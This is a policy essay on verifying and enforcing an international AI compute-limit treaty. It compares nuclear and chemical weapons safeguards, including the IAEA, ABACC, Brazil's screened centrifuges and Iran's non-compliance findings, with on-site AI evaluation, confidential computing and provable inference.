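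Nuclear suppliers have accommodated Argentina and Brazil. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export rules, agreed that a country buying enrichment or reprocessing technology should have an Additional Protocol. Until the country has one, the group accepts a regional accounting arrangement that works with the IAEA. In practice only Argentina and Brazil qualify for this exception, and they still depend on it fifteen years later.

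ABACC is a good substitute for checking declared material, because a neighbour with relevant expertise and its own reasons for suspicion checks the accounts. But it doesn't give the IAEA the wider information and access that a protocol would, so it is much less useful for finding hidden plants. The IAEA therefore cannot draw its broader conclusion about either country.

### What other treaties have done

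Two countries rarely set up a joint inspectorate like ABACC. In the 99 compliance mechanisms that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied, the parties to bilateral treaties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time and used institutional inspectors in only 4.9 per cent of cases. Multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors 47.4 per cent of the time. The researchers see this as strong precedent for giving a multilateral AI treaty its own inspectorate. They argue that hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to coordinate and that governments could dismiss a rival's findings as political.

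I draw a weaker conclusion. The bilateral figure of 4.9 per cent can represent only a handful of cases, and even multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors less than half the time. The percentages also don't measure how well the negotiators' choices worked.

Under a 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union that banned certain missiles, about thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and monitored every lorry that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Inspectors could monitor a chip factory's gate in this way, because chips have to leave by road, but they would not learn what the chips later computed.

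The dataset also contains ten clauses that forbid interference with satellites and other national surveillance, and seven that prohibit concealment. All of them come from bilateral treaties. An AI agreement with many members should include both kinds of clause, because much of the evidence about undeclared data centres would come from national satellites.

### A Euratom for AI

The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and fine the companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. If it also had inspectors, the Commission could collect and check chip accounts from every large data centre in Europe, including those that American companies rent, and pass the figures to an AI inspectorate. But it could not enter data centres in California or Beijing, so its main leverage over a foreign developer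 would be access to the European market.

Euratom's three-day court procedure would need to be faster for AI. Inspectors could wait three days for an order if a forbidden run took 37 days, as in the earlier example, but not if the limit had fallen so far that a forbidden run took only four days. The Commission's emergency procedure, in which it orders an inspection and the court reviews the order later, would have to become the normal one.

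An AI regulator could also legally own every advanced chip, as Euratom owns fissile material, while companies kept the right to use them. That might make confiscation simpler, but investors would dislike it, and Euratom's power to withdraw material comes from a separate article of its treaty. Temporary administration looks more useful. An administrator could take over a developer's chip accounts and computing logs for a few months while the company kept serving its customers.

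### American and Chinese inspectors in each other's data centres

The United States and China could set up a joint agency, modelled on ABACC, beneath the common AI inspectorate. American experts would inspect Chinese data centres and Chinese experts would inspect American ones. Both would report to the joint agency, which would try to resolve discrepancies before they became diplomatic disputes. Each country would have inspectors it trusted and a strong motive to detect violations by the other. Borrowing experts for short missions would also save on salaries. The experts would have to come from governments or universities, because no developer would want a competitor's engineer as an inspector.

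Several conditions that helped Argentina and Brazil are missing.

| Condition | Argentina and Brazil around 1990 | United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier dispute settled | Yes, the dams in 1979 | No, they still disagree over Taiwan and chip exports |
| New civilian leaders ready to end secret military projects | Yes | No comparable change |
| Rough parity | Yes, both had mastered enrichment | Partly; American AI clusters have about five times China's computing performance |
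| Nobody has the forbidden thing yet | Yes, neither had a bomb | Only for models that neither has trained |
| Compatible accounts | Yes, after years of technical meetings | No common system exists |

The fourth condition could be the most urgent. Dunlap thinks a body like ABACC would probably fail in the Middle East or Korea, where one side has nuclear weapons and the other does not. If the United States and China agreed on a limit above anything either had trained, neither would have to give up or reveal a forbidden model. But once either had secretly passed the limit, it would have a reason to keep inspectors out.

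Civilian government matters less than it first appears, since two military governments reached the 1980 agreement. Votkinsk is also a counterexample, because the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other while both had huge arsenals and neither had changed regime. However, they had rough parity and were monitoring factory gates, a much smaller task than keeping a common account of everything.

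Argentina and Brazil also both had reason to reassure outsiders, who could withhold nuclear technology. No outside power has similar leverage over the United States. A US–Chinese scheme would probably have to start small, perhaps with inspections at the gates of a few chip factories and at the same number of data centres in each country.

Other countries would worry about collusion. In the 1980s some American and European observers feared that Argentina and Brazil would build a bomb together. The United States and China might similarly overlook each other's violations while holding everyone else to the limit.

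The common inspectorate can protect against collusion between the two governments only by duplicating some of their joint agency's work. Suppose the joint agency has a 60 per cent chance of detecting a violation and the common inspectorate independently has a 50 per cent chance. Together they would have an 80 per cent chance. If the inspectorate saved money by relying entirely on the joint agency's measurements, the chance would fall to 60 per cent, and to zero if the governments colluded. An inspectorate that made its own checks would still have a 50 per cent chance if they colluded.

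The inspectorate and the joint agency could safely share routine work such as counting chips and replacing seals, provided the inspectorate recounted a random sample. The inspectorate should re-run computing records itself and make some unannounced visits without American or Chinese colleagues. It should also receive the joint agency's raw data automatically. Otherwise, a board like ABACC's governing commission could hold back a finding that embarrassed one side, because that commission has two members each from Brazil and Argentina, and either pair can prevent a majority.

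## Protecting secrets during inspection

A government that lets a rival's experts into its data centres will worry about what secrets they might learn. Nuclear companies had the same worry before the NPT. The IAEA now has legal rules and practical methods that let inspectors answer their questions while learning little else.

### What inspectors may ask, see and repeat

The IAEA's model agreement requires the agency to take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". The agency may not pass on what its inspectors learn to any state, organisation or person, except that the Board can receive the specific facts it needs and staff can see what their duties require. The agency cannot publish even a summary of a country's nuclear material unless that country agrees.

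The agreement also limits what the agency collects. The agency may request only the minimum it needs, and a state can keep especially sensitive design documents in the country and have inspectors read them there. American companies request this through the national regulator, the NRC. The NRC considers these requests separately from whether the public may see a document, so a drawing withheld from the public can still be sent to the agency in Vienna.

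A state can also refuse individual inspectors. The agency proposes a name and the state has 30 days to reply, or three months under the Additional Protocol, after which silence counts as consent. The state can withdraw consent later. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the director general can take the matter to the Board. In September 2023 Iran used this right to exclude about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country. Grossi condemned the decision, but the safeguards agreement allowed it.

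AI developers would have good reason to refuse an inspector who had worked for a competitor. An agreement could let each government reject, say, a fifth of the proposed inspectors without explanation and require evidence of a conflict of interest to reject any more. Without this limit, a developer could keep rejecting the few inspectors able to recognise a forged training record.

The Additional Protocol adds managed access, under which the state and the agency agree on how inspectors will conduct a visit. A state can ask for it to protect commercial secrets, keep a site safe and secure, or prevent the spread of knowledge useful for making weapons. But the arrangements must not stop inspectors from doing what is necessary to give credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

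Suppose inspectors want to know whether a workshop is secretly enriching uranium. The owner might lead them along an agreed route, log off the computers and cover an unrelated prototype with a sheet. The inspectors could still swipe the floor for uranium particles and measure the covered object. If it was too small to be a centrifuge, they would not need to see it. If it was the right size, the owner would have to show them part of it or settle the question in some other way.

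Some instruments protect a secret by reporting less than they measure. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA studied how inspectors could check plutonium from weapons without learning its shape or exact composition. They developed a detector that measured the radiation from a closed container and lit only a red or green lamp to answer each question, such as whether the plutonium was weapon-grade and whether there was more than an agreed amount. They never put it into routine use.

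The owner fears that such a detector secretly records the full measurement, and the inspectors fear that it shows green no matter what is in the container. One remedy is to build several identical detectors and let the inspectors choose at random which one to use and which to take apart. If the owner had rigged all of them, the inspectors would discover it when they opened one.

### Brazil's screened centrifuges

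In early 2004, IAEA inspectors visiting Brazil's new enrichment plant at Resende found parts of the site and its equipment hidden from view. The Arms Control Association reported that Brazil offered to let them test the uranium entering and leaving the plant and take samples nearby, but argued that it did not have to disclose every detail of the process.

The IAEA needed to know whether the plant matched its declared design and whether anyone could use it to make undeclared enriched uranium. Measurements at the declared entrances and exits could not settle this if the plant had other ways in or out, so the inspectors had to see how the pipes ran.

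Brazil wanted to hide its centrifuges from inspectors, claiming they were up to 30 per cent more efficient than earlier equipment. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil as Litmus Test* attributes the claimed advantage to a design with two magnetic bearings instead of one. Brazil reportedly feared that two hours' notice of an inspection would not leave enough time to cover the machines. Some outsiders suspected that it also wanted to hide how much of the design had come from abroad.

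Critics were unsympathetic. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) noted that the IAEA was already inspecting ten other centrifuge plants. *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* (2004), an article in Science, warned that the outcome would set a precedent for Iran and any other NPT member that built an enrichment plant.

On 19 October, three inspectors spent a day at Resende to see whether they could work under Brazil's restrictions. The head of Brazil's nuclear commission said the visit would let them compare the plant with the submitted blueprints (Dawn, *UN experts inspect Brazilian N-plant*, 2004). The inspectors could see pipes and valves but not other parts of the centrifuges (Arms Control Association, 2005). A compromise late that year let Brazil keep the bearings in the plant's first module covered, and the plant opened in May 2006.

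The compromise works because uranium has to enter and leave the machines through pipes. Inspectors can weigh the cylinders that supply the gas and those that collect the product and waste, measure the enrichment, and trace the pipes between the cylinders and the screens. If every pipe that crosses a screen leads to a cylinder they have weighed, they can account for the uranium without knowing how the bearings work.

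Inspectors who cannot examine a centrifuge have difficulty estimating how much it could produce. If they estimated a plant's capacity at 100,000 separative work units a year, but its machines were 30 per cent better than they assumed, the extra 30,000 units would be enough to make highly enriched uranium for more than five bombs. The screens around the centrifuges could also hide a small container attached directly to a machine. Unannounced visits, swipe samples and visits by ABACC's Argentine inspectors reduce this risk, but the IAEA accepted somewhat less assurance than full visual access would have given.

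### Rehearsing inspections with the chemical industry

In a chemical plant, a single sample can reveal a valuable recipe. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore has an *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, with rules for handling data, employing staff, protecting sites during visits and dealing with breaches. Inspectors sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave the job. The head of the OPCW must investigate alleged breaches and can waive an employee's immunity in serious cases. But the OPCW is not liable for what its staff disclose, so a company that loses a secret cannot claim damages from it.

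OPCW inspectors analyse samples on site where possible. They can set their equipment to a "blinded" mode, in which it compares a sample with a library of chemicals relevant to the treaty and displays only the matches. The company can watch the analysis and keep the rest of its recipe secret.

The treaty also lists methods of managed access for challenge inspections, the short-notice visits that no member has ever requested. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and limit analysis to whether listed chemicals are present. It may also let inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of opening all of them. If the host withholds anything, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question by other means.

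These protections take time to arrange. The host may take up to 108 hours (four and a half days) after the inspectors reach the country to let them into the site. Monitoring the exits during that wait could stop someone from removing a chemical reactor, but not from wiping a data centre's disks.

The chemical industry helped work out these arrangements. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, governments held trial inspections at working plants, including one in West Virginia in 1989. American manufacturers commented on drafts of the treaty, then urged the Senate to approve it. The trials showed companies which documents inspectors needed. British trials at military sites showed that a host could protect unrelated secrets while answering the inspectors.

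Negotiators drafted detailed confidentiality rules for inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, but American pharmaceutical companies still opposed routine visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it feared that inspections would expose those companies' secrets. AI developers might also oppose rules that were finished before they had tried them. Before agreeing on a text, governments could hold trial inspections at a few data centres, with experts in data theft acting as inspectors and experienced forgers acting for the developer. Companies would try to shape the rules to suit themselves, so the inspectorate should write the final version.

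### Inspectors as spies and as targets

The most serious known misuse of an inspectorate took place in Iraq. The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which searched for Iraq's banned weapons from 1991 to 1998, relied on governments to lend it most of its inspectors and to supply intelligence and equipment. In early 1999, American officials told reporters that US intelligence had used the inspections as cover for spying. The press reported that American agents had hidden equipment in the UN's monitoring system, without UNSCOM's knowledge, to intercept Iraqi military communications.

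Iraq had long accused the inspectors of espionage and had already stopped cooperating. The revelations made Iraq's accusations much more believable and damaged UNSCOM's reputation. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with a body that employed its own inspectors, but they did not enter Iraq until November 2002.

The IAEA also employs its inspectors directly, which makes it harder for a government to give them orders. An American–Chinese inspection scheme that used borrowed experts would be closer to UNSCOM. Both governments would probably assume, perhaps correctly, that the visiting experts worked for an intelligence service. The host should therefore supply all electronic equipment that enters the building, except instruments both sides have examined.

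Spies can also attack the inspectorate itself. In 2012 hackers published experts' contact details stolen from an old IAEA server. In 2018 the Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers near the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network.

METR, which evaluates AI models and handles developers' confidential data, has faced a similar problem. In February, METR (2026) reported using six levels of confidentiality, animal codenames for unreleased models, and separate copies of its software for each confidential evaluation. Staff also practise answering awkward questions, because even saying that METR has no access to a model can reveal something about a developer's plans.

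The following month, attackers found a researcher's personal server on which the login check had failed, and stole a key to publicly available models. They used about $600,000 worth of computing over three weeks. METR did not notice sooner partly because its normal work also uses a lot of computing. In May, other attackers searched METR's systems for weaknesses while a bug made some sensitive model data accessible. METR (2026) believes that these attackers never found the bug and that nobody took sensitive information in either incident.

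An inspectorate that held secrets from several leading developers would attract very capable attackers, so it should copy the nuclear practice of leaving sensitive documents on the owner's premises. Inspectors could seal the records there so that the developer could not alter them before the next visit.

### Secrets that fit in a sentence

Someone who glimpsed the bearings in Brazil's centrifuges would still need years of engineering to build a good centrifuge, whereas stolen model weights are ready to use. A rival may need months to apply a training method, but an inspector can remember its central idea without copying any files.

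Restricting what leaves the inspectors' computer would protect the model weights much better than it would protect the training methods. If the computer could release only yes or no answers, software altered to smuggle out information could leak at most 10,000 bits in 10,000 answers, or about 1,250 characters of text. Stealing a one-terabyte file of weights this way would take eight trillion answers, but 1,250 characters is enough to describe a useful training trick. Both sides would therefore have to examine the software as well as limit its output.

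Inspections could also expose the secrets of a developer's customers. Inspectors who re-ran a chatbot's answers could read medical questions or business plans that customers had typed in, a problem nuclear inspectors do not have. A protected computer should compare the new answers with the originals and show inspectors only whether they match.

Developers and governments could use four methods to keep secrets in the building. The simplest is for inspectors to analyse the records on site. They bring no devices, work in a locked room and leave with notes that the host has checked for unrelated secrets. This is possible now, but the developer controls the computers and could show false records, so inspectors would have to check the records against evidence from their own power meters and seals.

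Confidential computing reduces the need to trust whoever runs the machines. The model stays encrypted until it is inside a protected part of the processor, where only software that both sides have approved can use it. A white paper by Anthropic and the security company Irregular describes it as one part of a larger system for protecting weights. The technology is on sale and has worked in the British government's safety-testing trial with Anthropic. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cautions that existing chips may not withstand a well-resourced state. The 2025 attack on server processors supports that view, so for now the technology is suitable for cooperative developers but not for rivals.

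A cryptographic proof lets someone check a computation with mathematics instead of trusting the hardware. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that can prove a particular model produced a particular answer. The developer first publishes a commitment, a mathematical fingerprint that binds it to specific weights without revealing them. It can then attach a proof to any answer, and the proof would fail if the developer had substituted a different model.

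*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports tests on a 400-billion-parameter model. Each chip did about 72 times as much work as when running the model normally, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load. Checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (the fragments of text that models process) took about 17 seconds.

Proving every answer would be far too expensive, but inspectors could ask for proofs of a random sample after the developer had recorded its answers. Proving one answer in a thousand would add about 7 per cent to the cost of computing at the lower figure. If the developer had used a different model for 1 per cent of its answers, 230 random proofs would give inspectors a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of those answers. Inspectors could check all 230 proofs in a little over an hour.

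FlashProve is the most encouraging recent advance for this purpose, but it is not ready for use in a treaty. Its developers do not guarantee that their paper, the formally verified protocol and the working code match exactly. FlashProve can also prove that a declared answer is genuine, but it cannot show what the remaining chips were doing.

The fourth method is to re-run samples of a developer's work in a small data centre that both sides trust. Each side would help choose the chips, guard the building and inspect the software. Inspectors could buy 1,000 ordinary chips and take some apart to look for hidden circuits. If ten had been tampered with, inspectors would have to dismantle about 206 to have a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of them. At $30,000 each, the dismantled chips would be worth roughly $6 million. Inspectors would then have to recognise a malicious change among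 billions of transistors, which is harder than inspecting the inside of a radiation detector. Baker and colleagues list both trusted clusters and better ways to check chip designs among the work still to do. Governments that expect to need such a centre should start now, because making one that both sides would accept would take years.

### An evaluator inside Anthropic

METR's recent assessment of Anthropic shows what on-site inspection can achieve when a developer cooperates. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six people received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

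METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed data on test results, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR's staff. They guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

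Readers cannot check much of this reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to state its main conclusions and say whether they depended on missing evidence. It could also name some of what was missing, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks.

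The company's reason is plausible, since a competitor could learn where to look from numbers that show which improvements sped up the company's research. Earlier reviews had less of this difficulty. METR (2025) judged Anthropic's redactions to a report on sabotage risks justified on balance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, found no redactions important to its conclusions apart from those it noted. An inspectorate enforcing limits on AI development would often have to ask how quickly a developer improves its models, a question that comes much closer to the developer's trade secrets.

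Private access still helped the public. Anthropic's August risk report said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone who had read only the public report could not have pointed out this difference.

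The objection to keeping evidence secret is that outsiders have to trust the evaluator's judgement. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, September 2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. Companies do not yet make standard claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or reject, so other researchers need the evidence to debate the methods. The objection is weaker for chip counts, which inspectors can make by an agreed procedure, than for estimates of how much AI speeds up research.

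The IAEA also keeps much from the public, but a state cannot edit the agency's report to the Board. METR had no equivalent body to show the redacted evidence to. Creating one for AI would be difficult because American and Chinese developers would both strongly object to governing board members from the other country reading their training methods. The board could instead receive the figures needed to judge compliance, while a few experts acceptable to both governments examined the supporting evidence at the developer's site. Those experts could also settle disagreements between the developer and the inspectorate over redactions.

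METR was also in a weak position to insist. It took no payment from Anthropic except free use of the company's models for the work, but it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Partway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and improving its models' capabilities. A licence for frontier developers should set the checks in advance, bar the developer from dropping them, and list a few figures, such as total training compute, that the developer can never withhold from the board.

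## Reaching a finding and acting on a violation

IAEA inspectors and analysts gather the evidence, but the governments on the agency's 35-member Board decide whether a state has broken its agreement. Thirteen seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference elects the other 22 members for two years (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). No government can veto a Board decision, but only the UN Security Council can impose penalties that bind every country, and its five permanent members can veto them.

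### What the yearly conclusions leave out

Few states face such a vote. For most, the yearly evaluation ends in a standard conclusion. The weaker of the two main versions states that declared material remained in peaceful activities. This means only that inspectors found no sign that the state had diverted any of the material it declared.

For 2024 the IAEA drew this weaker conclusion about 31 states that had no Additional Protocol, which by elimination included Iran and Syria. Yet the Board had found Syria in non-compliance in 2011 and was about to find Iran in non-compliance too. Both findings were consistent with the weaker conclusion because they concerned undeclared material and activities.

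The broader conclusion also covers undeclared material, so its value depends on how thoroughly inspectors were able to search. It applies to a single year and is not a prediction of what the government will do next.

Sometimes the agency draws no conclusion about a state. Three members of the NPT had no comprehensive safeguards agreement in force at the end of 2024, so inspectors had no basis for judging them. The agency is not accusing a state when it draws no conclusion, although Iran's case shows that the lack of a conclusion can lead to an accusation.

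An AI inspectorate should also keep the two questions separate. Each year it could report whether a country's declared chips had been used only for permitted work and, separately, whether it had seen any sign of undeclared clusters. The second answer would take much longer to reach. Findlay (2016), in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, points out that even Australia and Canada, which cooperated fully, waited many years for the IAEA's broader conclusion.

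### From an inconsistency to the Security Council

Suppose a state has declared no nuclear work at a warehouse, but a sample from the building contains uranium particles. Analysts notice the conflict when they compare the state's reports with inspectors' results and outside information. The agency asks the government to explain, then checks the answer, perhaps with another visit. Many inconsistencies turn out to be clerical errors or forgotten material. If this one has no such explanation, the director general can report it to the Board.

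*Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (Goldschmidt, 2009) describes the response to non-compliance under the agency's Statute, which sounds automatic. Inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who passes the report to the Board. The Board makes a formal finding, calls on the state to correct the violation, and reports the case to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The Board can cut off the agency's own assistance and recommend that the General Conference suspend a state's membership rights, but it cannot impose sanctions.

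In practice, governments have a lot of discretion. Findlay notes that they have never agreed on a definition of non-compliance, and that comprehensive agreements do not use the word but cover the subject in two paragraphs. Paragraph 18 allows the Board to demand any action it considers "essential and urgent" for verification. Paragraph 19 allows it to report a state to the Security Council if the agency cannot verify that no diversion has taken place, so the Board does not have to prove diversion. The Board must first give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it.

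In 2003 the United States wanted ElBaradei, the agency's director general, to describe Iran's conduct as "non-compliance", because the Statute would then seem to require a referral. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran and did not want a referral yet. The agency's lawyers concluded that the director general could choose whether to use the term, and ElBaradei wrote of "breaches" instead. By 2016 the agency's staff had not used "non-compliance" in any later case.

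Some discretion is sensible, since violations range from a late form to a secret enrichment plant. But it also lets governments treat similar violations differently.

### Seven cases compared

The table counts from the first strong evidence available to the agency or the public, which is partly a matter of judgement.

| Case | First evidence | Board finding | Time | At the Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
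| Iraq | May–June 1991 | July 1991 | About two months | Had already ordered Iraq to disarm |
| North Korea | Mid-1992 | April 1993 | Under a year | Asked it to stay in the NPT; no sanctions until 2006 |
| Libya | December 2003 | March 2004 | Under three months | Received the case for information only |
| Iran, first finding | August 2002 | September 2005 | Three years | Received the case in February 2006, then imposed sanctions |
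| Iran, second finding | 2019 | June 2025 | About six years | Received the case in September 2026; has not acted |
| South Korea | August 2004 | None | – | Board did not refer the case |
| Egypt | 2004 | None | – | Board did not refer the case |

The Board acted fastest when the facts were no longer in dispute, which is when a quick finding is least needed. Iraq had just lost a war, and Libya had confessed and was handing over its equipment. Iran contested the evidence and had allies, so its cases took years.

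South Korea admitted in 2004 that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium with lasers in 2000 and had separated plutonium in the 1980s. The amounts were tiny, about 0.2 grams of uranium and less than a gram of plutonium. The Board expressed serious concern that November but took no further action. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) calls this "a free pass" and cites a Washington Post report that South Korean officials had threatened to undermine ElBaradei's re-election.

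The Board had good reasons to be lenient, because South Korea had itself disclosed the work and then cooperated. But the Board could have made a finding of noncompliance and still been lenient, as it was with Libya.

Egypt's case received even less attention. The director general reported Egypt to the Board in 2005 for "repeated failures to report nuclear material and facilities", as quoted in a Carnegie Endowment analysis. Goldschmidt, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, complained in a separate Carnegie article that the agency's later annual reports barely discussed Egypt and so gave the false impression that the matter was settled.

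An AI agreement could reduce this unevenness by defining grades of violation in advance. A late chip report might bring a warning, while unexplained computing above the limit would always require a formal finding. The Board would then decide only the penalty.

### What followed for Iran

After the 2006 referral, the Security Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium. Iran refused, and the council imposed several rounds of sanctions. Under the 2015 deal, Iran shipped out most of its enriched uranium and took many of its centrifuges out of service. Resolution 2231, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), ended the earlier sanctions once the agency confirmed that Iran had taken the agreed first steps.

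The resolution also had an unusual procedure, known as snapback, for restoring the sanctions. Any party to the deal could notify the council of a serious violation. The old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could block their return with a veto. The United States left the deal in 2018. In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany used the procedure, and the sanctions returned a month later. According to the *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the Board, six earlier resolutions came back into force.

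By then the Board had made its second finding. The agency had been asking about possible undeclared material since 2019 (IAEA, 2025). From June 2020 the Board repeatedly passed resolutions asking Iran to cooperate but did not find a breach, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program*. In May 2025 the agency reported that three of four suspect locations had belonged to a secret nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s, according to a Reuters story on MyJoyOnline. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June, and Israel attacked the next day.

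A year later, on 10 June 2026, the Board adopted another resolution by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. It recalled the 2025 finding and did not make a new one, but it added a second ground for referral by drawing on both paragraphs of the safeguards agreement. The case now included Iran's failure to account for its declared stockpile, as well as the old traces at undeclared sites. The resolution called access to the declared material "essential and urgent" and stated that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion.

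On 9 September, 15 months after the finding, the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. China, Russia and Niger voted against, eight countries abstained, and one could not vote because of unpaid dues, according to diplomats cited in Liechtenstein's *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The council is unlikely to act because Russia and China joined Iran in condemning the decision, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

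Eight days later Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend the mandate of the experts who monitored the restored sanctions. Eleven of the council's 15 members voted for it, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Russia argued that Resolution 2231 had expired in October 2025 and that the council had finished with the subject. The snapback procedure had prevented a veto from blocking the sanctions, but it could not make Russia and China enforce them.

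### Leaving the treaty

A state under investigation can also withdraw from the NPT, which lets any member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. The state must describe those events to the other members and the Security Council, but it needs no one's approval. Its comprehensive safeguards agreement normally ends when it leaves the treaty.

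North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993, after the IAEA demanded a special inspection, but suspended the notice in June, one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice and claimed that only one more day was required. Other governments never settled whether the withdrawal was valid. North Korea had already expelled the IAEA's inspectors, and it went on to separate plutonium from the roughly 8,000 fuel rods they had been monitoring. It tested a bomb in October 2006.

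Iran's parliament is also considering withdrawal from the NPT. Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reported the bill in September, and Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported that the debate was still going on in November.

Three months' notice of withdrawal would be far too short for AI. A developer whose chips can perform 10^27 FLOP a year could complete almost two and a half runs of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. A longer notice period would help only while inspectors still had access. Governments could also agree that chips bought under the treaty stay under inspection after a country leaves. Goldschmidt has proposed a similar rule for nuclear material and asked the Security Council to adopt it before anyone knows which state it will affect. Suppliers could enforce such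 a rule against a country that needed more chips, but could hardly enforce it against one that made its own.

### When inspection works and enforcement fails

Wasil's argument about an "IAEA for AI" rests on this gap between finding a violation and stopping it. In Iran, the agency reported what it found, but the 2015 deal weakened when an American president changed policy. Wasil takes two other examples from the chemical weapons treaty. The OPCW found that Syria had violated the treaty and suspended some of its rights in 2021, but Russia blocked tougher measures in the Security Council. In 2024 the United States determined that Russia had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, but the OPCW opened no official investigation into the allegation.

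The two chemical weapons cases support the claim that great powers can shield their allies and themselves. Iran's first case supports it less clearly, because the permanent members agreed on sanctions for nine years, and these helped bring about the deal.

Wasil still sees value in inspection. Reliable evidence gives governments something to act on, even if the council does nothing. The United States and the European Union, for instance, placed their own sanctions on Iran's oil and banks. Detection also gives governments time. The public learned of Natanz in 2002, long before the plant could make enough material for a bomb, and diplomats had 13 years to reach an agreement. For AI, Wasil argues that a treaty need not be permanent, since it would be meant to allow time for safety research.

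This is a good reply as long as detection comes early. Inspectors detected false statements by North Korea in 1992, 14 years before its first nuclear test. Governments used some of that time well but still failed to prevent the test. Early evidence may also encourage a military attack, which can leave inspectors knowing less than before.

Enforcement between the two leading AI countries would probably depend on retaliation. In August 2022, Russia halted American inspections under New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, and it suspended its participation the following February. The United States responded by revoking Russian inspectors' visas, as Wasil and colleagues describe, and both sides promised to keep to the treaty's numerical limits. If China broke an AI limit, the United States could declare itself free to exceed it too. This threat is credible and may deter a violation,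 but carrying it out would end the restraint the AI treaty was meant to provide.

### Findings that take longer than a training run

Nuclear procedures can be slow because building a bomb is slow. The same developer, with chips that can perform 10^27 FLOP a year, would need about 37 days for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Libya's case, one of the fastest in the table, lasted long enough for two such runs. Iran's first case lasted long enough for about 30, and its second for about 60. If the limit fell to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, a run at the limit would take about four days, probably less time than the Board would need to arrange a meeting.

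A late finding would also achieve less against an AI developer. Iran had no bomb in 2005, so governments could still hope to prevent one. A developer that has finished a forbidden training run has the model, and nobody can verify that it has deleted every copy. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so after three years the Board might be judging a model that had become ordinary. It could still impose a fine or withdraw a licence, which might discourage the next developer. Inspectors would need the power to act before any finding if they were to stop a run in progress.

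### Alarms that need no accuser

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a monitoring network that would look for anomalies in electricity data, chip export records and patterns of cloud use. Anomalies would automatically trigger visits, while routine visits and requests from governments continued. The automatic visits would at least bring inspectors to the site before any finding, and they would not require a government to accuse a suspect with a powerful patron.

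Suppose the alarm goes off when a developer's unexplained computing reaches a tenth of the 10^26 limit. A developer using all its chips on a forbidden run would reach that point in 3.7 days. If inspectors then had two days to arrive and the developer had five more to explain itself, it would have completed at most 30 per cent of the run by the deadline. With the lower limit, the alarm would go off after ten hours, but the run would finish before the explanation was due, so the affected racks would have to stop as soon as the alarm went off.

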